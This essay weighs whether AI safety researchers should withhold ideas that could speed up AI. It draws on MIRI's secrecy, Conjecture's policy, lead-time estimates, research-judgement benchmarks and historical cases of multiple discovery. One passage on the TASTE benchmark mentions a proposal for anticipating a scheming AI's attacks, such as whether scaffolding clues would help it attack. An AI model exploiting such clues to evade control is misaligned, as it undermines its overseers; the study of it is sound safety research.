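The author objected to what the post calls individual withdrawal, in which people who worry about AI avoid working on it or publishing about it. A government ban would affect everybody, and an agreement between the leading companies would affect all their staff. Individual withdrawal affects only those who are already worried, so it leaves the work to less cautious people.

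The post gives examples of advice that its author thought went too far. Some of it told people to leave capabilities research, and some concerned safety work, including MIRI's 2018 rule. Soares had asked interpretability researchers to eventually keep their work closed, and the research group Convergence Analysis had suggested that they consider safer topics. Zvi Mowshowitz had advised against funding AI companies and was wary of people building applications on language models. The author worried that a young person who followed all this advice would not do a doctorate in AI, publish anything or write an app.

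One critic of secrecy norms argued that they made safety research worse and kept it from the people who build AI. Nobody can work out how to build an aligned general AI without learning something about how to build a general AI, so researchers who avoid every topic that might advance capabilities will avoid the ones most likely to help with alignment. The critic also thought that warnings about AI persuade the public largely because famous AI researchers endorse them, and that those researchers became famous by advancing AI.

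Steven Byrnes found the tone annoying and thought the post exaggerated, but he agreed that most of the downsides it described were real. In the comments, the author recommended that most people stop thinking about timelines and ask only how to reduce risk. Byrnes called this a really bad plan, because timelines affect risk and some actions would shorten them a lot for almost no benefit. He decides case by case what to publish. He finds this stressful and never knows whether he got it right, but he thinks it is far better than a blanket rule.

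Byrnes also thinks it is clearly right to withhold an idea that would be important if true and that nobody could build AGI without discovering. He keeps such an idea to himself, though he may go on thinking about it. If it is right, somebody else will eventually publish it, and he can then discuss it freely. This avoids much of the harm Millidge described, since Byrnes doesn't need to convince anybody that his idea is dangerous. But it works only if the alignment research that depends on the idea can wait.

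Another commenter disagreed with the author about public credibility, arguing that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent academics who warn about AI, are trusted partly because they don't work for the leading companies. The author replied that both had earned their standing by publishing research that advanced AI, which younger researchers were now being told not to do. The two largely agreed that losing such people would matter mainly in the long run. Someone else argued that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models, so researchers lose little by leaving capabilities research.

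The author claimed that the trade was bad on almost any view of how valuable a slowdown would be. That claim depends on how much withdrawal slows AI, which the author left readers to estimate. One commenter wrote that safety researchers' total effect on AI capabilities "effectively rounds to zero". If so, keeping quiet has gained very little, and even modest harm to safety research would outweigh that gain. But their effect may have been small partly because some of them withheld their best ideas.

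### What people who worked at MIRI reported

Most of the public evidence about working under secrecy comes from MIRI, and much of that comes from one person, Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. In 2021 she wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she had said little publicly about her experience, largely because she was afraid. She gave a longer account that December in *Occupational Infohazards*. She left more than a year before MIRI announced its publication policy, so her account concerns the secrecy that preceded the policy.

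According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project would then have to say so. They were supposed to talk to Soares instead, who would connect people with similar projects. She said people constantly encouraged her to think about the harm publishing could do, but not about the good it could do or the harm of concealment. Her most serious complaint was that staff and donors couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was also secret.

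Taylor and Soares disagree about one conversation. Taylor recalled him telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available. By her account, he wouldn't say how to put them together because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself. She took him to be claiming knowledge that nobody could check. Soares replied that he hadn't meant that the pieces were probably available, and hadn't expected either of them to produce a working design. Taylor added his reply to her post but maintained that her interpretation was reasonable. Whoever remembers it better, a misunderstanding like this is hard to clear up when people think the details are too dangerous to discuss.

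Taylor also wrote that the secrecy contributed to a psychotic breakdown she had a few months after leaving. She described many other influences, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had mainly blamed someone else in her social circle. Her account is important testimony about how the rules affected her, but it can't show how much they contributed to her illness.

Other people who were there partly supported Taylor's account. One confirmed that Soares and Yudkowsky had told the team some things might have to stay secret, and that MIRI had applied basic precautions. Another had worked for six years, first at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI, and then at MIRI. This person's experience had been very different from Taylor's, but they said that didn't make hers false. It is therefore fairly clear that MIRI was secretive in those years, but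 much less certain that it had the motives Taylor saw.

A reader who went through *Occupational Infohazards* point by point complained that Taylor often presented inferences about people's motives as facts. For instance, she quoted a friend who considered MIRI's rule against discussing research a standard tactic of abusive cults. The reader answered that cults separate people to stop them from comparing how the cult treats them, whereas MIRI's rule, as Taylor described it, covered only research. That seems right, although a rule can do harm even if nobody intended it to.

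People familiar with classified work thought the secrecy between colleagues was fairly normal. Military and intelligence organisations tell even trusted staff only what they need to know, because anybody can make a mistake. Taylor replied that MIRI could have let people say they were working on something secret without saying what it was. The stricter rule hid only who had a secret project, and she thought nobody could learn much about AI from that. Kosoy had asked for guidelines on withholding dangerous results, but she also found it very extreme to make people go through an executive just to hide that a project existed. She thought MIRI was overconfident that it could do without outside criticism.

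Some of this caution lasted into the 2020s. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a small team that started at MIRI in September 2022 and spent one week in six talking to Soares for about four hours a day. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes a MIRI researcher, apparently from this team, as saying that they had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). They had feared that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. The researcher thought they had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

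### Taylor's argument about conflict

Taylor made a more general argument in another essay that month: when people call something an infohazard, there is usually a conflict of interest, and often a hidden one. She started from a standard result in decision theory. Suppose someone must choose an action *a*, which will bring her some amount of benefit *u*, and can first observe a fact *o*. If she reasons perfectly, then

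Σ_*o* P(*o*) max_*a* E[*u* | *a*, *o*] ≥ max_*a* E[*u* | *a*].

The left side is what she can expect if she learns the fact before choosing, and the right side is what she can expect if she doesn't. Learning the fact can't make her worse off on average, because she could ignore it. Information can therefore harm a perfect reasoner only through what other people know or do.

Taylor then examined 33 kinds of hazard in Bostrom's catalogue. She classed 12 as clearly adversarial and found actual or possible conflict in nine more. Most of the others relied on people reasoning imperfectly. She concluded that people should be suspicious of anyone who withholds information from them for their own good. In her view, cult leaders do this to keep control, and followers can't assess the leaders' reasons without the missing information.

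The mathematical result has little bearing on capability ideas, because people in this debate rarely claim that such an idea would hurt the person who hears it. The conflict is also quite open, since safety researchers say they don't want AI companies to have these ideas. Taylor's suspicion is more useful inside an organisation, where leaders withhold their reasons from staff who share their aims.

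### Which costs better rules could avoid

Soares reported in 2018 that closed rooms helped MIRI's researchers think more freely, which is compatible with Taylor's account. People in the closed rooms could talk openly to everyone else there, while the rule she described stopped colleagues from asking one another about their work. Keeping discussions within a group can make its members freer, but they lose much of that freedom if they also have to keep secrets from each other. An organisation that drops its internal restrictions will probably have more leaks, which is why Conjecture wanted such restrictions.

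Even well-run secrecy prevents outsiders from criticising an idea or building on it, and makes it harder for newcomers to learn. MIRI had expected harms like these. An organisation can do much more to reduce the other harms of secrecy. It can let staff say that they have a secret, let them find collaborators without going through one executive, and ask someone outside management to review claims that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share.

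A safety organisation can also give staff someone to talk to in confidence. One commenter assumed that military and intelligence organisations employ therapists who are allowed to hear about secret work. But a former employee of a US company that did classified work had the strong impression that people could lose their security clearance for reporting a mental health problem, so they had good reason to hide it. A safety organisation would need to promise that nobody will lose access to their project for seeking help.

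False claims that an idea is dangerous are harder to prevent, because someone has to examine the idea and perhaps test it. Millidge expected requests for such reviews to overwhelm any trusted group. The group could instead examine a random sample of withheld ideas and publish only how many were new and how many worked. Researchers would then have some reason to search the literature before calling an idea dangerous.

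## Can researchers tell whether their own idea is dangerous?

Most people with a capability idea have no group to review it, so they have to judge it themselves. They need to estimate how likely the idea is to work in the large models that AI companies train, and how much it would speed up AI if it did.

The researcher who noticed redundant components in a language model might guess that there is a 2% chance companies could leave one group out of their largest models, and that this would save 10% of the computing. To turn the saving into time, she needs to know how fast AI is advancing anyway. Suppose better methods, better chips and bigger budgets together multiply the effective amount of training by *g* each year. A method that saves a fraction *f* of the computing is then worth

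ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

years of progress. If *g* is 3, a 10% saving is worth about five weeks and a 1% saving about three days. If *g* is 10, the 10% saving is worth only 17 days. The real effect would be smaller still if somebody else was about to find the same thing.

The formula is easy to apply, but her 2% and 10% are both guesses. People in this debate have proposed very different ways of acting on such guesses.

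### Two published tests

Millidge thought people should call an idea an infohazard only if they had strong evidence that it met four conditions:

- It improves capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- People in machine learning don't already know about it.
- It has no use for safety.

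Conjecture started from the opposite presumption. It gave its staff five examples of information to treat as dangerous:

- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique that trains networks faster
- a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for training networks faster
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

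The company took this position because it thought that some leaks would do little harm and others a lot, and that it was "usually not clear ahead of time which is which".

The two tests disagree about many harmless ideas. Suppose a researcher notices that a computer training a language model handles several texts at once and pads the shorter ones with blanks to match the longest. If it puts a text of 100 words with one of 1,000, it works through 2,000 places, 900 of them blank. Grouping texts of similar length would avoid most of the waste. Engineers have done this for years, but she doesn't know that.

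Under Millidge's conditions for keeping an idea secret, she can tell anyone. She has no evidence that the gain is large or that it holds at scale, and a quick search would show her that the trick is common knowledge. The trick meets only the condition that it has no use for safety. Under Conjecture's list, she should presume it dangerous because it looks like a new technique for training networks faster. If she worked at Conjecture, she would have to keep quiet even after the search, because she would then know that someone at the company was interested in a published technique, which is also on the list.

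The company's guidance was a little looser than its list, since staff could openly discuss an idea that was unlikely to improve capabilities and would also help alignment. Grouping texts by length would not have qualified, because it does nothing for alignment.

Millidge's conditions give a strange answer for the finding about redundant components. The finding might help safety researchers understand how models store facts, so it fails the condition about safety uses. Taken literally, the conditions rule out calling it an infohazard, even if it turned out to make training 100 times cheaper. Millidge probably didn't intend this, since he asked readers to use common sense and said he was arguing against overuse of the label. It would make more sense to compare how much the finding would help safety with how much it would speed up AI, as the two researchers who wrote about publishing interpretability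 work proposed.

### Waiting for proof

Testing whether an idea works at scale is itself capabilities research. It produces tested code and a measured result, which would help a company far more than the original idea. Most safety researchers couldn't afford the experiment anyway. If they followed Millidge's conditions strictly, they could count almost no idea from outside a large company as dangerous until a company had tried it, and by then it would be too late to withhold it.

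Some important ideas might also fail the test despite being right. An alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience made this objection to Millidge. If AGI still needs major discoveries, he argued, today's systems are like aeroplanes and AGI is like a rocket nobody has built. Early rockets would do worse than aeroplanes, and for a long time they wouldn't fly at all, because nobody had invented the fuel. He thought the most dangerous AI research in the world was by obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models do nothing impressive, since fully understanding the brain would show people how to build something like it.

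He may be right about neuroscience, but this reasoning is hard to use as a test. Nearly any piece of theory could turn out to be part of something larger, and no experiment on the piece alone would rule that out.

Like Wentworth, he thought the harm depends largely on who shares an idea and who hears it. Somebody has probably already proposed the next major discovery unnoticed, so an unknown person who names it correctly does little harm, while a famous researcher who explains it in a conference keynote might do a lot. Conjecture similarly advised its staff to take more care around capabilities engineers, executives and people with large followings. This advice is useful because researchers usually know more about their audience than about whether their idea works.

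Conjecture also had a way to get some evidence of how dangerous an idea was without publishing it. If an employee wanted to run an experiment that might improve capabilities, the company could split it off from a public project, run it in secret, and make it public if it proved harmless. A safety organisation would still be doing capabilities research, but with fewer people watching. A researcher working alone also has no company to run such an experiment for her.

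### What she can check herself

A researcher can start by searching the literature, which creates nothing that could leak. But the search can mislead her, because many apparent gaps may be the unpublished failures that Millidge described.

If she searches and finds nothing, she should therefore usually be less worried. Suppose 5% of ideas like hers work, somebody has already tried this one, and people publish 80% of their successes but only 10% of their failures. If she finds nothing, the chance that it works falls from 5% to about 1%. If there is only an even chance that anyone has tried it, the chance that it works falls only to about 3%. This inference is weaker if companies keep their successes secret.

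*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some support for the view that gaps are mostly dead ends. The study had six language models read research published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, then compared these with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the real papers, most of all on how likely they were to succeed, and gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the human ideas had already worked well enough to become papers. The ratings are also only forecasts, and an expert may mark down an idea because it is unfamiliar.

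A small experiment gives better evidence about whether the idea works, but the result may not carry over to a large model. If a method saves 20% of the computing in a small test and the saving halves with every tenfold increase in training, it saves only 1.25% in a model that gets 10,000 times as much training. A saving could also start at 1%, which a small test would probably miss, and double with every tenfold increase to reach 16% in the same large model.

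She can also fool herself by trying several versions. If ten versions have no real effect, and chance moves each measured result by about one percentage point, the best of the ten will look like a 1.5-point improvement on average. Still, small tests are sometimes informative. Results on Fu and colleagues' tiny artificial tasks correctly predicted that H3 would handle real language better than earlier state space models.

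Any experiment leaves code, results and notes, and code was the first item on Conjecture's list. The company warned its staff that Google Docs keeps a document's editing history, so deleting a sentence from a shared file doesn't get rid of it. A researcher who uses a commercial AI model for help also has to type the idea into an AI company's system.

A researcher who can't judge her own idea can ask an expert she trusts. But the people who know most about how methods behave at scale mostly work for AI companies, so they are also the riskiest people to tell. An expert's dismissal is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Millidge, who thought most supposedly dangerous ideas were not dangerous, also wrote that many ideas that worked very well would have seemed stupid or impractical to almost everyone who first heard them.

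### How well people judge ideas nobody has tried

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about untested ideas. The ideas were proposals for AI safety research, so the results are only indirect evidence about ideas for improving AI capabilities.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate a scheming AI's attacks when existing tests don't cover them. The model proposed measuring whether clues inside an AI's scaffolding, such as delays, would help it attack. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers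 in the other pair. By chance, they would match half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Match before discussion | Match after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Only judgments made with strong confidence after a discussion were clearly better than chance, and they made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. When the two scores also differed by at least two points, the match rate rose to 83%, but there were fewer than 20 such pairs.

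These numbers make the researchers look less accurate than they may have been. If two people each pick the better proposal with probability *a*, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

A 53% match then means each is right about 62% of the time, and a 68% match means each is right 80% of the time. People with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes, in which case their true accuracy is lower. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell from the study who was right.

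Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Talking to a colleague can correct mistakes like these. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Someone with a capability idea mainly wants to know about such matters, and she may learn from a conversation only that her colleague has a different hunch.

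The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and might have done better with a day. But they were judging full written plans, which contain more information than an idea mentioned in conversation.

Language models did worse than researchers. The final benchmark has 92 of the clearest comparisons, and Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers match the preferred answer on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%, barely above the range that chance could explain with so few comparisons. The worst matched it on about 41%, and every score except the best was close enough to 50% to be due to chance. The comparison slightly favours people, because they had discussed their answers and the models had not. Even so, asking a chatbot whether an idea is good seems a poor substitute for asking a colleague.

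The team also had to judge the dangers of its own work. One reader complained that Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, could use the benchmark to improve its models' research judgement in general. A team member replied that it was unclear how far judgement about safety research would carry over to capabilities, but that they expected the method to help safety researchers more. The team shares the data only with AI safety researchers who ask for it. This seems a sensible compromise, but the reply relies on the same sort of hunch that the participants disagreed about.

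Two other benchmarks cover machine learning more broadly, but neither measures how much a method would speed up AI. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the standard. A paper can be sound and make no difference to what AI can do. In *TastyBench*, leading models compared summaries of papers and were bad at predicting which would gain citations faster. Its creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure of a project's worth.

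### How much one working idea is likely to matter

Even an idea that works may save a company only a few hours. Ruthenis thought a few ideas account for most progress. Millidge thought progress comes from very many people, but he assumed their impact follows a log-normal distribution, in which most contributions are small and a few are enormous. The two views are more similar than they sound, because a log-normal distribution can be nearly even or extremely lopsided, depending on its spread.

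Suppose that 2% of untested ideas work, the sizes of the working ones follow this distribution, and the median working idea is worth a day of progress. If *g* is 3, a day of progress saves about 0.3% of the computing. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of an idea's size.

| σ | Average working idea | Share of total gain from the best 1% of working ideas | Chance that an untested idea is worth 30 days or more |
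|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 days | 9% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 2 | 7 days | 37% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 3 | 90 days | 75% | 1 in 390 |

Transformers and chain of thought have clearly mattered far more than the typical paper, which suggests that papers vary widely in how much they matter. But famous successes are not a representative sample, and these figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

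In every row, a single untested idea almost certainly doesn't matter. But with the widest spread, an untested idea is worth nearly two days on average, because a very rare one is worth years. A researcher can't learn much about those rare ideas from her own experience. Even in the bottom row, there is an 88% chance that none of her first 50 ideas was worth a month.

Good judgement improves these odds but doesn't settle whether an idea is dangerous. Suppose 1 idea in 1,000 is dangerous, and a researcher flags 80% of the dangerous ones but also 20% of the harmless ones. The *TASTE* participants would have been about this accurate when they were strongly confident, if their mistakes were independent. About 1 in 250 of the ideas the researcher flags will be dangerous, compared with 1 in 4,000 of those she doesn't. The flagged ideas are 16 times as likely to be dangerous as the others, but nearly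 all of them will still be harmless.

A flag like that is a good reason to look further before deciding anything. The researcher with the redundant components could search the literature first, then leave one group out of a small model and see whether the model gets worse. Most ideas would probably fail at one of these steps, leaving her with nothing to hide. If hers passes both, it is much more likely to matter than when she first thought of it, and asking someone who knows how large models behave becomes more useful but also more dangerous.

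## Would someone else have found the idea soon anyway?

Suppose the finding about redundant components does make training cheaper. Publishing it would still do little harm if an engineer at an AI company was going to notice the same thing next month. The harm depends on the lead time, which is how much earlier an idea becomes known because someone disclosed it. People who favour publishing often say that someone else would have found the idea anyway, but they rarely say whether that would have taken a week or two years.

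### A simple estimate

Multiplying three guesses gives a rough figure for how much one disclosure speeds up AI:

expected days gained = *p* × *s* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the idea works, *s* is the fraction by which it would speed up AI progress, and *L* is the lead time in days. An idea that makes progress 5% faster moves the field ahead by one extra day for every 20 days that pass, but only until others would have found it.

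In one invented case, a small trick has a 1% chance of working and would make AI progress 5% faster, and somebody else would find it in 180 days. Publishing it would advance AI progress by an expected 0.09 days, or about two hours. In a second invented case, a deeper idea has a 10% chance of working and would make progress 50% faster, and nobody else would find it for 720 days. Publishing it would advance progress by an expected 36 days.

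The deeper idea is ten times as likely to work as a small trick, has ten times the effect if it does, and would take someone else four times as long to find, so on average it speeds up AI 400 times as much. If a researcher publishes 99 small tricks and one deeper idea, she speeds up AI by about 45 days on average, and 36 of those days, or 80%, come from the deeper idea. She could therefore be right that her typical idea isn't worth hiding and still do most of the harm by publishing the one exception. The deeper idea has a 10% chance of speeding up AI by 360 days and a 90% chance of having no effect.

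The estimate best fits ideas that make research itself go faster. A cheaper way to train models gives a one-off gain. If it is worth five weeks of progress and becomes known six months earlier than it otherwise would have, AI companies are five weeks ahead for those six months, and then they are where they would have been anyway. Some of the gain lasts if they use the better models to speed up their research. Otherwise, the head start matters only if something dangerous happens during those six months.

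An idea can also become obsolete before anyone rediscovers it. If a trick for training today's models becomes useless in three years, its effective lead time is at most three years, however obscure it is.

The guess of 720 days is the most doubtful. Thousands of people are looking for anything that would make AI progress 50% faster, so someone else might soon find such an idea. If that would take 60 days, publishing the idea gains three days instead of 36.

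### Chain of thought

Chain of thought is the best-documented example in AI. Christiano used it in 2023 to argue that such innovations depend little on any one person. By his account, people at OpenAI discussed the idea before the company trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and several outsiders found it independently within two months of the model's release.

In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern dates the public discovery to July 2020. Some of the discoverers had early access to GPT-3, and others were playing AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on it. The model usually failed at simple multiplication, but users found they could get it to give the right answer by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

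Gwern explains the improvement with a toy calculation. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole problem right 59% of the time. If writing out the steps raises its accuracy on each one to 99%, that rises to 95%. Gwern suggests that a developer might need a model more than ten times as large to get the same improvement without the trick.

GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, but most researchers didn't take it up until much later.

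- July 2020: users of GPT-3 and AI Dungeon 2 find that step-by-step dialogue helps with arithmetic. EleutherAI later rediscovers it.
- November 2021: a group that includes researchers at Google publishes a paper on "scratchpads", in which a model writes down intermediate results.
- January 2022: another group at Google publishes the paper that gives chain of thought its name and shows large gains on standard tests.
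- May 2022: a further paper shows that the words "let's think step by step" are often enough.

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the paper that introduced GPT-3 and the one that named chain of thought. Throughout that time, a model already available to outsiders was much more capable than most people realised.

This history offers support to both sides. A player who noticed the trick in August 2020 and kept it secret would not have delayed its spread, because other people were already posting about it. But someone who tested it properly and published a convincing paper that autumn might have brought its wide use forward by a year. If wide use made AI progress even 5% faster, that extra year would have moved AI progress ahead by 18 days.

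A year is probably an overestimate. Christiano thought the idea spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick didn't yet work very well. Gwern reports that it seemed to help only models with more than about 80 billion parameters, and hardly anyone had one in 2020, so many readers of an early paper would have had no suitable model to try it on.

Still, the example shows that how soon others would have had an idea can differ greatly from how soon they would have demonstrated it. This fits Wentworth's view that impressive demonstrations are what get people's attention. A researcher may change a good deal by running experiments that everybody else has neglected, even though mentioning a trick that others have also noticed changes little.

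### Agents and reasoning models

Christiano likewise thought that people had developed tools for language-model agents, like LangChain and AutoGPT, several times independently, and that the tools caught on before they worked. The nearly simultaneous release of AutoGPT and BabyAGI supports his view. ARC Evals may have inspired AutoGPT, but it probably brought such programs forward by weeks or a few months at most. Reliable agents took much longer, partly because companies first had to train models to act as agents.

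The timing is clearer for reasoning models. OpenAI released a first version of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning, and that results improved with more training and more time to reason. It didn't publish the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

In January 2025 two Chinese companies released models of the same kind, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. Each company published a paper explaining its method, which relied largely on rewarding the model for reaching correct answers. Neither needed the more elaborate techniques that many outsiders suspected OpenAI of using, such as searching a tree of partial solutions. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the best public models when it came out, exactly the time since o1's release.

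DeepSeek and Moonshot had a hint, because OpenAI had told every competitor that the approach worked and roughly what it was. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. 130 days is therefore how long they took to work out the details once the main point was public. Nobody knows how long it would have taken without the announcement. Both companies may have been working on the approach already, since training models on checkable answers was a fairly obvious next step after chain of thought. But OpenAI had the method for some time before it released anything, so the full delay from its discovery to R1 was longer than 130 days.

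A safety researcher's hint that an idea works may matter more than the details. If she says publicly that a kind of training works surprisingly well but won't explain how, she may already have lost much of the lead time.

### How often researchers make the same discovery

Historians and sociologists have studied this question for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in which people had independently made the same discovery or invention. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 such cases. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton also noticed that people had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early 19th century.

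Merton thought that independent discovery was the rule, and that discoveries by only one person were the ones that needed explaining. One of his arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, is that scientists worry a great deal about who publishes first, which suggests that they expect others to be close behind. When only one person seems to have made a discovery, it may be because the others heard the news and stopped. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley draws a similar conclusion from surveys of hundreds of important technologies, reporting that almost all of them were invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working independently.

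Lists like these show that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, because their compilers look for examples and know the famous ones best. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to count all the discoveries in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%.

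Hill and Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins. Biologists deposit each finished structure in a confidential database before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein. This had happened with 2.9% of proteins. The rate seems much lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about one for every 5,000 successful applications.

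Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an abandoned idea would wait for someone else to publish it. If the chance that someone does so is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody does falls to 12%. The table extends his calculation to higher rates, assuming the yearly chance stays the same.

| Chance each year that someone else finds the idea | Time until a rediscovery is as likely as not | Chance that nobody finds it within two years |
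|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 27 years | 95% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 81% |
| 50% | 1 year | 25% |
| 90% | 3.6 months | 1% |

Nobody seems to have measured the rate for AI. Several people found chain of thought within two months, so its rate must have been near the bottom of the table or past the end of it. The rate for a minor trick that applies to one kind of network could be near the top.

Clancy finds that other people are more likely to discover the same idea if it looks important beforehand. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein's structure was likely to attract, using only what biologists knew before they started, and found that many more teams worked on the proteins with higher estimates. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of redundancy for its main ideas but little for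 the details. Important ideas that didn't look important beforehand are an exception, because few people search for them. If one person gives up on such an idea, it may be a long time before anyone else finds it.

This makes the estimate harder to use. A researcher can recognise the danger of an idea that would obviously speed up AI, but such an idea probably has a short lead time. The hypothetical idea worth 36 days has both a large effect and a long lead time, so it probably looks unpromising, perhaps even to the person who has it.

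How she found the idea is some evidence of whether others would soon find it too. Lemley notes that when only one person makes an invention, it is often because of an accident or an error in an experiment. If she combined two popular papers from last month, a hundred other people have probably read both. If she found the idea because of an unusual background or a mistake in her code, fewer people are likely to find it the same way. She found the redundant components by accident, but companies are always looking for parts of a model they can remove, so somebody would probably have tried removing these before long.

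When countries are cut off from each other, researchers in one also don't always find the ideas found in the other. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides received each other's journals more than a year late, and the subjects they worked on became less similar. Later the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and his students developed whole areas of mathematics that Americans barely worked on. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy adds that the sudden arrival of this work had no obvious effect on the overall quality of American mathematics, perhaps because Americans had already learned of the most important ideas or had found them independently.

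### Public-key cryptography

In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to send coded messages first had to share a secret key with the recipient. Armed forces and banks sent keys by courier, at great expense. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh explains the solution with a padlock analogy. The recipient makes many padlocks that fit a single key, leaves them open at post offices everywhere, and keeps the key. Anybody can lock a message in a box with one of the padlocks, but only the recipient can open the box.

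James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, had thought this obviously impossible, so nobody had any reason to look for a way to do it. He changed his mind when he found a wartime Bell Telephone report on masking speech with noise that the listener added and could therefore subtract. In bed one night, he wondered whether ordinary codes could do the same, and he proved in a few minutes that they could. His colleagues didn't find a practical method until 1973. The agency kept all of this secret, and Americans discovered the same things independently.

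| | Secret British report | First public version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on multiplying large prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A way for two people to agree on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

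The last gap is misleadingly short, because Ellis says Malcolm Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. The discoveries seem to have been independent. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* says that Diffie first heard hints of earlier secret work in the early 1980s, and that he accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

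The public got all three discoveries without a leak, which someone could use to argue that withholding is pointless. But three to six years is a very long delay in AI. With a lead time of 6 years and 5 months, an idea that sped up progress by only 2% would put the field about 47 days ahead. However, few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1970, and far more people would be looking for a comparable idea in AI today.

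According to Singh, nobody at GCHQ could find a practical method for about three years after Ellis's breakthrough. Then two young mathematicians, Clifford Cocks and Williamson, heard about the problem, and each devised one in less than an hour. The hard part was seeing that there was a problem worth solving. If Ellis had told a few outside mathematicians that such a code was possible, Britain might have lost most of its lead without revealing any mathematics.

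The British researchers didn't anticipate every kind of public-key code. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one in 1978 that Ellis says nobody in the closed community had thought of, though it turned out to be weak.

### Nuclear secrets, 1939 to 1941

Physicists faced the same question about lead times before the Second World War. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried in early 1939 to persuade other physicists to withhold their results on chain reactions to keep them from the Nazis. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first dismissed the idea.

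In March 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and the physicists at Columbia both found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. This was the key question because those neutrons could split more nuclei. The Columbia group sent its papers to a journal and then asked it to delay them, but the French had already published. Szilard's friends asked the French to hold back later results. The French refused, partly because they didn't believe that everyone else would keep quiet and they expected to lose the credit.

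Weart points out that the French overestimated their competition. Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, but the French believed that scientists everywhere were working hard on the question of neutrons, and Fermi had written to Joliot that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission. Each group could truthfully say that the other was about to find the same thing, so neither gained much by withholding alone. If both had withheld the finding, it might have stayed unpublished for much longer.

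The same trap exists in AI, where a company may build something only because it expects its rivals to, and they may be reasoning the same way. A safety researcher who estimates a lead time therefore needs to ask who else has the idea and whether they would keep quiet too. If five cautious people have it and nobody else is close, they might achieve a lot by all withholding it, even though any one of them would achieve nothing by withholding it alone.

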